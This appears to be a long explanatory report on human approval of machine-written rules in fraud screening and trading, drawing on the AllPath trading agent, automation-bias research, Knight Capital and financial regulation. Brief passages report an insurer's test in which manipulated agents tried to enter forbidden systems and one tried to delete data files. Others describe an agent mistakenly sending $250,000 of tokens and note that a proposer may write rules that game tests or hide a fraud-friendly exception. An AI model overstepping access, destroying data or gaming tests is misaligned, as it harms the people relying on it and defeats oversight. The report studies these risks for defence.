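A limit on the value of each transaction makes sense for deciding which actions need human approval, but it would miss most rule changes. The shop's candidate rule treats 1,000 orders a week differently, and each might be small. A better trigger for human review of a rule change is the most it could cost in a week, which for this candidate was $138,000 before any outcomes were known.

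Firms also have to revise their triggers as agents change. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they get new tools or prompts. A trigger that suited an agent able only to read accounts may be far too loose once the agent can make payments. The final guidance also drops a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the guidance in which a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't allowed to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

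### AllPath: one trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent that revised its own rules for two and a half weeks with human approval and then for five weeks without it. Zhang helped build the system and is its only operator. The agent's main account traded simulated money at real market prices. A second account mirrored Zhang's own investments but never sent an order.

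Each trading strategy is a file that both the agent and the operator can read. It contains the reason for the investment, the buying and selling rules, an authorisation level and a status. The authorisation level determines whether a rule notifies the operator, waits for approval or trades automatically. During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules of every active strategy with current prices. After the market closes, a language model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and may propose revisions. It can look up prices and past trades, but it can't place orders or approve anything.

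Code gates, deterministic checks that block an order or a rule change that breaks a stated limit, stand between a proposal and its effect. One caps the value of each order and the number of trades a day. Others let a revision through only if

- the strategy file is identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent worked from;
- the version number has gone up;
- the revision changes nothing except the reasoning and the rules.

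A revision can therefore never alter the authorisation level or the status. The agent can tighten a stop-loss (a rule that sells when the price falls to a set level), but it can't stop the monitoring of a strategy or give itself permission to trade without approval. When a check fails, the file stays unchanged and the proposal returns to the queue.

These checks keep the file consistent and the agent within its permissions. None of the gates Zhang and Li describe tests whether the new rules would lead to better trades than the old ones, so a well-formed revision would pass even if it led to worse trades.

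### A screen that shows the current state

An approval screen can mislead if it shows a proposal only as it looked when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent drafts two revisions from the same file, and the operator approves one that tightens a stop-loss. If the operator later approves the other, it could silently restore the looser stop-loss, because it was drafted from the old file. A reviewer whom Zhang and Li describe as independent found this fault before the code went live, by acting out attacks on the system instead of only reading the code.

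When the operator opens AllPath's screen, it now compares each proposal with the current file and shows a warning if the file has changed since the agent wrote the proposal. The code checks the file again before applying the revision. If a newer draft from the operator's chat with the agent replaces an older one, the approval link for the older draft stops working.

The screen for an order shows the price that triggered it next to the current price. In the system's demonstration data, a rule to buy shares in the chipmaker AMD below $155 triggers at $154.62, but the price is $164.15 by the time the operator looks. The screen shows the 6.2 per cent rise, so the operator can see that the reason for buying no longer holds.

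Approval delays alone caused trades to miss the rules' price limits. The agent recorded that approvals took roughly 20 minutes to two hours on fast-moving shares. One rule meant to buy below $1,030 bought at $1,034, and another meant to sell above $1,050 sold at $1,038. A screen with current prices lets the operator reject such an order, but the operator still can't trade at the earlier price.

### Two vetoes, then eleven removals

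From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. Zhang approved four of the six revisions and vetoed two. The median delay was 8.8 hours. The shortest was 11 minutes, and the longest, which included a weekend, was 80.7 hours.

The first revision corrected the limits on how much stock in the chipmaker Nvidia the account could buy. They had been written as percentages, such as 12, but the code used decimals, in which 0.2 means 20 per cent. A limit of 12 therefore meant 1,200 per cent, which the account could never reach, so the limits had no effect. The agent noticed the error and proposed working limits, which Zhang approved.

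In both vetoed proposals, the agent suggested buying chip shares near the current price, because they had risen so far that the strategies' rules for buying after a fall could no longer be triggered. Both proposals passed the code gates, but Zhang rejected them because semiconductors tend to move in cycles, and decided to wait for prices to come down again. A person can add this kind of judgement about changing conditions. It is unclear whether the judgement was right, since Zhang and Li report no returns, and Zhang wrote down the reason for the vetoes only in September.

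From the evening of 27 August, Zhang let revisions from the nightly review take effect as soon as they passed the code gates. By 2 October the agent had applied 56 revisions, each within about two minutes, including 24 on the account that never sends orders. The system would have returned to human approval if the main account had fallen too far from its peak, but this never happened.

| | Human approval | Automatic application |
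|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 to 27 August | 27 August to 2 October |
| Revisions from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | – |
| Blocked by code gates | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision or effect | median 8.8 hours | about 2 minutes |

The 56 revisions added 19 rules. Zhang later removed 11 of them through the chat, a median of eight days after the agent had added them. Human oversight therefore continued, but after the rules took effect instead of before. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because Zhang may have been reorganising the strategy for other reasons. Four of the removals were of the same rule, which Zhang took out of four strategies on the same day, so the 11 removals were not all separate judgements.

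The agent also edited 67 conditions in existing rules, and Zhang never restored any of them to its earlier value. This suggests that a pre-approved change plan should let the machine adjust existing conditions within limits but require a person to approve new rules. The evidence is thin because it covers only one operator over five weeks, and Zhang may have changed some of those conditions again without restoring the old values.

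Zhang and Li don't claim that either arrangement was safer. The periods came one after the other, in different markets. Six proposals are also too few to estimate a veto rate, since two vetoes out of six give a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 78 per cent. No real money was at risk, and an operator who could lose some might have been more careful or interfered more.

The shop can use the two delays to estimate what a gate is worth. Holding back a rule that saves $17,100 a week for 8.8 hours costs about $900. Leaving a rule that loses $17,100 a week in place for eight days costs about $19,500. If the approver catches every rule that loses that much, the gate pays for itself, leaving aside her time, when such rules make up more than about 4 per cent of those she reviews. If she catches half of them, the threshold is about 8 per cent.

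### Faults that neither the code nor the approver caught

The most serious problems in AllPath arose in running strategies and recording orders, not from bad proposals. For several days all four live strategies had the status "draft", so no code was watching their prices and none of their stop-losses could work, yet every page displayed them as normal. Later, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. This used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place.

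Zhang found both faults by hand. An approver who looks only at proposed changes would have missed them, because nobody had proposed anything. AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy the code doesn't monitor, and treats a missing order number as an error. A promoted fraud rule could fail the same way if someone forgot to switch it on, so the shop's approval screen should show which rules are running as well as which await a decision.

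### When people approve too easily

Zhang read the proposals closely enough to reject two on their merits. Experiments suggest that many people would not read them that closely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, affects experts too.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affect doctors' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. The doctors were free to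 ignore the advice, and their training had taught them to evaluate it critically.

Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
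|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People also miss problems more often when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In a staged process, the better the shop's tests are at removing bad rules, the rarer bad rules become at the approval gate, and the more easily the approver gets used to saying yes.

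All three experiments tested mostly quick judgements of single cases. An approver who has a week to study one rule and its results may do much better. But if the proposer sends her 40 rules a week, she won't have that much time for each, and her task will be more like the radiologists'.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most of them rely on people to do things that research shows they do badly, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms easier to defend, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that official instead of on whoever chose the system.

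The shop may treat a manager's approval as a substitute for evidence. Suppose it promotes a rule after a weak backtest because "a manager will review it anyway", and the manager then approves it because "the statistics team has tested it". Nobody has properly checked the rule, but the shop will probably be more confident in it than if there had been no gate.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that justification. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. His argument applies most strongly to oversight by officials who see a recommendation on each case and have little time to question it. It applies less strongly to the approval of rules, where the approver can see test results and has time to ask for more. Even so, a shop that relies on its approver should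 be able to show how often she catches a bad rule.

### Fewer decisions, with better preparation

The shop can start by sending the approver fewer rules. Code can reject rules that are malformed or use forbidden facts, and the statistical tests can discard most of the rest.

Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a design of this kind from Google Cloud, with an example that processes invoices. An expert who sees a mistake describes it in ordinary language, and a language model writes a correction rule. Before the expert can approve the rule, fixed code runs three checks:

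1. Is the rule in the required format?
2. Does it apply to the invoice that the expert complained about?
3. Does it also apply to other invoices in a sample of past cases?

If the rule misses its target, the model broadens it. If it matches other invoices, the model narrows it, for example by adding a supplier's name or a range of amounts. After three attempts, the expert sees the rule with a warning about any remaining unintended matches. The rule takes effect only if the expert approves it, and the software records who approved it, when and for which cases.

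Omran and colleagues overstate the case when they call this a guarantee of correctness, because the checks establish where the rule applies but the expert still has to judge whether the correction is right. The checks also favour narrow rules, and a rule narrowed to one supplier may fix one complaint but leave the same mistake in place for every other supplier. The researchers don't report how many rules experts approved or rejected, so readers can't tell how much the checks improve those decisions.

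They suggest that some organisations may need two-step approval, in which an administrator or senior manager approves the rule after the expert does. They don't report testing this. The expert could usefully judge whether the correction is right, while the manager decides whether the organisation should apply it and who will be responsible for it.

The approval screen also affects how carefully people think. For the shop's candidate, it should show

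- the rule in plain words, next to the incumbent;
- the number of orders that would get a different answer, with a random sample of them;
- the estimated saving with its interval, and the number of rules the proposer tried;
- the worst result from replayed attacks;
- the assumptions behind the figures, such as the $30 cost of a blocked sale.

The random sample matters because a proposer that picks its own examples will tend to pick ones that make its rule look good. Having the approver write down what she expects the rule to do before she sees the recommendation may also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this sort with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Making people decide first, or wait for the AI's suggestion, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People also liked those designs least, so a team that chooses its approval screen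 by asking approvers which one they prefer may choose the wrong one.

### Checking the approver

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of how careful an approver is. Suppose two in every hundred rules that reach the gate are bad. A careful approver who catches 90 per cent of them would veto about 1.8 rules in a hundred, and a careless one who catches 10 per cent would veto 0.2. After a hundred decisions, either might well have vetoed one rule or none. In AllPath, Zhang decided on 54 revisions through the chat in the second period and rejected only one. People often ask for the changes they discuss in a chat, so most of these revisions may have been what Zhang wanted.

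Seeded test cases show much more clearly how often the approver catches faulty rules. Airports use them in luggage screening. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The shop could occasionally add a rule with a known fault to the approval queue. One might use a fact that isn't available at the checkout, and another might show excellent savings that all come from a single day. If the approver caught 12 of 20 such rules, her catch rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 81 per cent.

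Seeding also shows the approver bad rules more often, which should help her stay alert. Code must prevent a seeded rule from taking control, even if she approves it. The seeded faults must also resemble real ones, because otherwise an approver can learn to recognise the tests without getting better at catching real faults.

A second reviewer can catch some of what the first misses. If each catches 60 per cent of bad rules and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84 per cent. Their mistakes won't be independent if the second reviewer can see that the first has already approved, or if both rely on the same misleading summary. The shop should therefore collect both verdicts before showing either reviewer the other's. It could also ask one of them to argue against the rule. The reviewer of AllPath's software had a similar task, and of the 20 faults and incidents that Zhang and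 Li list, such reviews caught 13 before the code went live.

All this takes staff time. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan argues that banks should find out which checkpoints catch serious problems, which change the outcome and which only add delay. The shop could do this by recording the approver's reason for each veto and running the vetoed rules in shadow mode. If most of them would have saved money, she is rejecting good rules. She may still have been right to reject some of them, for instance because they were unfair, but the shadow results can't show that.

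## Why some designs let only approved rules control money

In some designs, a machine may write rules, but only a fixed, readable rule that a person has approved can block a payment or place an order. These designs don't let a language model judge each order itself, however good its results. This holds even though the shop could test the model with shadow mode, a live trial and an error budget, and a manager could approve it much as she approves a rule.

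The argument for this has five premises:

1. A fixed rule that passed a test is the same rule that later acts.
2. A person can read the rule before it acts.
3. Code can cap the largest loss.
4. A named person can answer for the rule.
5. Some losses are irreversible, so finding the mistake afterwards isn't enough.

The conclusion is that a machine may propose but not execute. The premises are mostly true, but several support only a weaker conclusion.

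### What each premise supports

When a rule is fixed, its test results are relevant to what it does later. A language model that judges every case afresh is harder to predict from tests, because a seemingly cosmetic change can alter its decisions. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 recommend each day how boldly to invest a share portfolio. When they removed the written explanation from the required reply, the recommended action changed on 57 of the 117 days they could compare.

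A firm can also freeze a learned model. A neural network on the firm's own server, with unchanging weights and no randomness, gives the same answer for the same order every time. The need for consistency therefore justifies freezing whatever system makes the decisions, but it doesn't favor a readable rule over a learned model.

Code can cap a model's losses as well as a rule's. The shop's daily cap on newly allowed orders limits their cost to $30,000 a day, whether a two-line rule or a neural network picks them. That cap wouldn't limit the losses from a fault that blocked every order, which would cost the shop nearly $3 million a week in sales, so the shop also needs a cap on blocked orders. Daily caps limit only how fast the shop loses money, so the total loss depends on how soon someone notices the fault.

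A named person can approve a neural network, but she can explain less about its decisions. If a customer asks why the shop turned her away, a manager using the candidate rule can answer that the account was one day old and the addresses differed. With a neural network, the manager can give its error rates and explain why she accepted them.

The case for checking an action beforehand is stronger when the action could cause a large, irreversible loss. Money sent to a fraudster is rarely recovered, while needlessly asking a customer to confirm her address wastes a minute of her time. The risk of irreversible loss therefore justifies strict control over payments but very little over address checks.

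The remaining advantage of a rule over a frozen, capped model with a named owner is that people can read it. Reading mainly helps find conditions that no test case triggered. Suppose the proposer's rule ends with "unless the delivery note contains 7731". If none of the million orders in ten weeks contained that number, the clause had no effect on the results, but a fraudster who knows about it can get any order past the rule. Someone reading the rule will see the clause and ask what it is for. In a neural network, the same exception could be spread over thousands of numbers, and nobody could find it by looking at them.

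People overlook things in long rules, so software should help by counting how often each condition applied during the shadow run and listing the ones that never did. The shop can then test each of those conditions on invented orders or delete it.

### Knight Capital's unused code

A condition in its code that nobody had tested for years cost the US broker Knight Capital over $460 million on 1 August 2012. The system was ordinary deterministic code that any programmer at the firm could have read, and no model made the decisions. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

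1. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this until a counter showed that the customer's order was full.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
3. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the software. They didn't retest Power Peg.
4. In 2012, they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on.
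5. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
6. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect that an order was full.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, about 19,000 per order. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of single orders would probably have stopped few of these trades.

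Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff were supposed to watch a screen that showed positions but not limits and gave no automatic alerts. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second, too soon for anyone watching the screen to react. An automatic stop at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss.

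From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9.30.

The new code worked correctly on the seven servers that had it, but Knight wrongly assumed that it was running on all of them. A firm that relies on a fixed rule has to check every machine, for instance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running file with that of the approved one. Knight released the code in stages from 27 July, but this didn't help because the orders that triggered the fault began only on 1 August. The case shows that a rule still needs a working cap even if it is deterministic and readable. It isn't an argument for letting models act, since a model with the same access to the market could have done the same damage.

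### Lobstar Wilde's quarter of a million dollars

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. According to Finder, a financial comparison site, an OpenAI employee built it with $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, it tried to send a stranger a small tip but instead sent its entire holding of its own token.

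Reports of the amount vary. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that someone asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, and that the agent sent about 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. The tokens were worth roughly $250,000 at the market price, so the intended gift was about $250. ForkLog values them at $440,000 because the price rose afterwards. However, few people were buying, and the recipient reportedly managed to sell only about $40,000 worth.

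The cause is uncertain. ForkLog repeats one X user's theory that the agent misread a raw number from another program. Fixed rules can have this kind of fault too, as AllPath's wrongly scaled limits on Nvidia stock showed. But a fixed rule repeats its mistake whenever the same case comes up, so a few test transfers would probably expose it. An agent may convert the units correctly in ten tests and still get them wrong in a later transfer.

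The episode is good evidence for checking irreversible transfers, such as blockchain payments, in advance, but weaker evidence that only rules should move money. A cap of $1,000 per transfer, in code the agent couldn't change, would have stopped this payment and still allowed the $500 gifts the agent made to other users in the next few hours.

### Three ways to divide control

Designers can keep the machine out of live decisions, let it supply one input to a fixed rule, or let it act within limits.

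| | Only approved rules act | A model feeds fixed rules | A model acts within caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine decides live | Nothing | A score or label | Each action |
| What a person can read beforehand | The whole decision | How the rules use the score | The caps |
| What a new model version can change | Future proposals | Scores, within the range the rules accept | Any action the caps allow |
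| What limits the loss | The rule and any caps | The rules, the range of the score and any caps | The caps |
| Example | AllPath while every revision needed approval | Jia and colleagues' trading system | Coinbase for Agents |

In Jia and colleagues' system, fixed code ranks about 160 shares by how much they have risen over one and three months, picks ten and decides how much of each to hold. A language model reads news about each company and the economy, and gives a score for each. A company's score can change the size of its holding only slightly. The code averages the economy score with one calculated from market figures, and uses the result to decide whether to keep 0, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the portfolio in cash. The model also writes advice on how much to buy, but the code ignores it. A person authorises the final trades.

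The researchers give a language model a task only if it meets three conditions. The input must be text, since a formula can handle numbers. The output must go to fixed code and must not place an order or set its size directly. The model must also provide information that no simpler method already supplies.

This arrangement limited the effect of changing the reply format. The recommended action changed on 57 of 117 days, but the model's numerical scores barely moved, and the cash level that the fixed rules derived from them changed on only seven. Jia and colleagues also simulated letting the recommended action set the cash level directly. With the original format, the model chose to hold 5 per cent in cash on 113 of 117 days. A rule that always holds 5 per cent produced a similar simulated return without any model. They decided not to let the model set the cash level directly.

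Feeding a model's output into fixed rules has its own weakness. When the model's reply is unusable, the code falls back on a simpler method, such as counting positive and negative words. This happened with 27.7 per cent of replies to the largest batches of headlines, so on the days with most news, even someone who had read all the rules couldn't tell which method would supply the score. The researchers have since started to record which method produced each score.

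From 11 March to 28 August 2026, the system's paper-trading account gained 34.5 per cent, against 14.4 per cent for SPY. This headline result is not evidence about the model, because the account ran on the fallback methods throughout. It is better evidence about fixed rules. No holding was supposed to exceed 25 per cent of the portfolio, yet the account at one point fell 26.8 per cent from its peak, compared with 6.3 per cent for SPY. The cap did little to protect the portfolio because its shares fell together.

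Ordinary investors can now let an AI agent trade for them. Finder compared the published terms of products that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull launched in 2026. "A model acting within hard caps" describes only some of them:

- Coinbase for Agents uses a separate account, and the customer limits the capital, the assets and the size of each trade.
- Robinhood also uses a separate account, so the customer can limit the loss by limiting the deposit. It notifies the customer of every trade but doesn't supervise the agent.
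- Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and its terms describe no separate one.
- SoFi's product, Composer, trades by rules that the customer sets in advance and can backtest, which makes it closer to a system of approved rules.
- Public requires the customer to approve each agent before it starts.

Every company leaves the risk of a bad decision with the customer. US investor insurance doesn't cover that risk either, because it replaces assets missing from a failed broker, not money lost on a poor trade.

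A limit on the size of each trade doesn't cap total losses. Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000 and allows $500 per trade. If the agent lost $2.50 each time it bought and resold a share, doing so 200 times in a day would lose $500, with every trade inside the limit. The customer needs a cap on total losses, and the agent should stop trading when it reaches that cap until she restarts it.

A firm can use different designs for different actions, and a model should decide less when an action is harder to undo. The shop could let the model decide when to ask customers to confirm an address, up to 200 times a day. It could use the model's reading of a delivery note as one input to a blocking rule, and let only approved rules send refunds.

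### Whether readable rules perform worse

The most obvious objection to rule-only control is that it wastes a learned model's ability to combine hundreds of weak signals. A rule short enough to read may use three or four. If the model would stop more fraud, insisting on a rule costs the shop money every week.

Google has shown that a readable rule can be good enough for a very large system. Its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads. Of the simulator-tested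 systems the survey compares, only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

Google DeepMind lists "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" as advantages of readable code, alongside strong performance. Readability therefore mattered to the company, but the announcement is not evidence that Google gave up a better learned policy to get it.

Researchers have tried learned policies for the same kind of work. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports that they perform better than traditional methods but that a significant gap remains before companies can use them in practice. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) identifies the lack of interpretability as a key obstacle and offers a way around it. The researchers train a neural network to schedule jobs, record its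 decisions in many situations, and fit a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) to those records. They report that trees made this way can do better than trees trained on the task directly. The network is thus used to propose a rule in the form of a tree, but because the tree only approximates the network, a firm would have to test the tree itself before using it.

The evidence that trading models do better when they act directly is weak. Xia and colleagues found trading costs reported for only 47 of the 80 systems they reviewed, and a profit figure means little without those costs.

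Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Many firms use one and add a second program to explain its decisions. Rudin argues that such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She wants models whose own workings people can follow.

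Suppose the shop used a black box, and a second program meant to explain it gave the same answer on 99 per cent of orders. On the other 1,000 orders a week, the explanation must be wrong, because it would have led to a different decision. Even where the two programs agree, they may have reached the answer in different ways. A readable rule doesn't need a separate explanation, since anyone can follow the conditions it applied.

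A language model's explanation can also be unreliable. Jia and colleagues asked their model to consider several market indicators without supplying them, and about half of its usable replies mentioned at least one. The model also counted the good and bad headlines about each company. In 5.8 per cent of the replies where the count and the score were each clearly positive or negative, the two disagreed. The code used the score, so anyone who relied on the count in those cases would have misunderstood the decision.

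*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It recommends always trying to build a readable model that is as accurate as a black box, and criticizes most people for never trying.

That advice is hard to follow for some kinds of data, although Rudin does offer examples from medicine and image recognition. No known short list of conditions can interpret a mammogram or a customer's email as well as a trained model can. It can help to split the task so that a model detects whether the email mentions a gift card and a fixed rule determines what to do, but the model's part is still a black box.

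A deeper objection is that good testing can replace understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. If a frozen model has beaten the incumbent in a fair trial, the shop has the same kind of evidence for the model as it would for a rule that passed the same trial. Readability may also add less than Rudin hopes, because reviewers often approve a machine's mistakes.

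The comparison with aspirin is weaker when someone is looking for a rule's weaknesses. Fraudsters adapt to a rule in a way that headaches don't adapt to a drug, by looking for orders that the trial didn't contain. A proposer that earns approval by passing tests may also write a rule that does well only on those tests. In both situations, reading the rule can reveal what the trial missed. Strong test results matter more than readability when future cases resemble the tested ones and nobody gains by exploiting an error. Readability also helps fraudsters if the rule leaks, because they can see that they need only wait two days, which they would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

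The shop can measure the cost of readability by running the best available black box in shadow mode next to the candidate, with a few random releases to supply the missing outcomes. If the black box would save $20,000 a week and the candidate $17,100, the readable rule costs $2,900 a week, or about $150,000 a year. A manager can then decide whether being able to inspect and explain the rule is worth that much, which is an easier decision if the difference is only $200 a week.

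### Many rules, old rules and slow approval

A large set of rules may be unreadable even if each rule is readable. Uber keeps thousands of rules in one engine. With 200 rules, the shop would have 19,900 pairs that might affect each other, and no approver will check every pair.

Each of Jia and colleagues' fixed rules makes sense by itself, but the rules interact in a way that a reader could easily miss. The code selects shares by their past rises and uses the composite score only to decide how much of each share to buy. Yet when the researchers doubled the weight of that score in a simulation, the list of selected shares changed on nine days. This happened because a later version of the rules keeps a share that the account already owns as long as it stays in the top 15. The score changed what the account bought, and what it owned changed the next selection.

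The shop can prevent many interactions by restricting what rules may do. If every rule can only block orders, and no rule reads another's results or a shared counter, the sequence in which they run doesn't matter. The only immediate effect of adding a rule is then the extra orders it blocks, which the shadow log lists. "Allow if" exceptions violate this restriction, so the approver should check them much more closely. After every change, the shop should also run the complete set on stored orders and remove rules that no longer block any orders the others miss. Even with these measures, people can't understand 200 rules as a whole by reading them. To find out how the set treats students, for example, the shop has to run it on students' orders.

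Fixed rules can also become outdated, because fraudsters can change tactics days before the next approval meeting. A learned model has the same problem, since it too reflects past cases. A model that retrains itself every night may keep up better, but an untested version would then take control every morning. A change plan approved in advance reduces the delay, and it could specify how much fraud must increase before software may switch to a stricter version of a rule.

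Approving rules in advance causes delay only when a rule changes. Once the shop has approved a rule, the system can apply it to an order in a fraction of a second. A system in which a person approves each action is much slower, which is why AllPath missed some of its price limits. Code should be able to suspend a rule without approval as soon as the rule breaks a limit, and so should any member of staff on duty. Knight had no procedure for halting its router when it malfunctioned.

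These remedies aren't enough for some tasks. If attacks change every hour and each needs a new rule, waiting for a person to approve it may cost more than the mistakes she would catch. Letting a model act within caps is then the better choice, provided the firm can afford to lose everything the caps allow.

### What the law requires

Trading and banking regulations contain much of the same argument, but not the part about people being able to read the decision rules. The US rule on market access and the main EU articles on testing trading algorithms require controls and accountability, but not readable decision rules.

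The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give their customers access to one. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires controls reasonably designed to

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders with an unsuitable price or size, and apparent duplicates;
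- let only authorised people and accounts use the trading systems.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer's AI agent. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight's $2 million limit didn't meet the rule's requirements because it couldn't reject an order. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

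These limits protect brokers and markets more than savers. An agent could gradually lose all the money in a customer's account without breaking any of them. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, applies its rules to AI tools as it does to other technology, but Finder points out that FINRA didn't write them with customers' own trading agents in mind.

The EU's requirements are closer to the stages of testing and approval. Articles 5 to 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that leads to orders,

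- it must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress;
- it must do this in an environment separate from live trading;
- a person whom senior management has designated must authorise the deployment;
- it must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of trading venues.

The tests must take place away from live systems, so a shadow run on the live platform can add to them but not replace them. The firm must also keep a record of each material change, including who made it and who approved it. Both entries must name a person, so if a language model wrote the change, the firm presumably has to name whoever put it into the software. A neural network could meet all these requirements if the firm tested it, set limits on it and named the person who authorised it.

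US banks have more freedom. For 15 years, supervisors referred to SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices.

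The guidance recommends testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards and subjecting it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get changes made. It mentions measures of interpretability and comparison with other models as options for checking some models.

A machine-written fraud rule could fall outside the guidance. The definition of a model excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. If a bank's language model wrote "block if the account is under two days old and the addresses differ", the guidance wouldn't cover the language model. It might not cover the rule either, unless the statistical work behind the two-day limit counts as theory. The guidance lets banks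 choose suitable controls for anything it doesn't cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day as the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.
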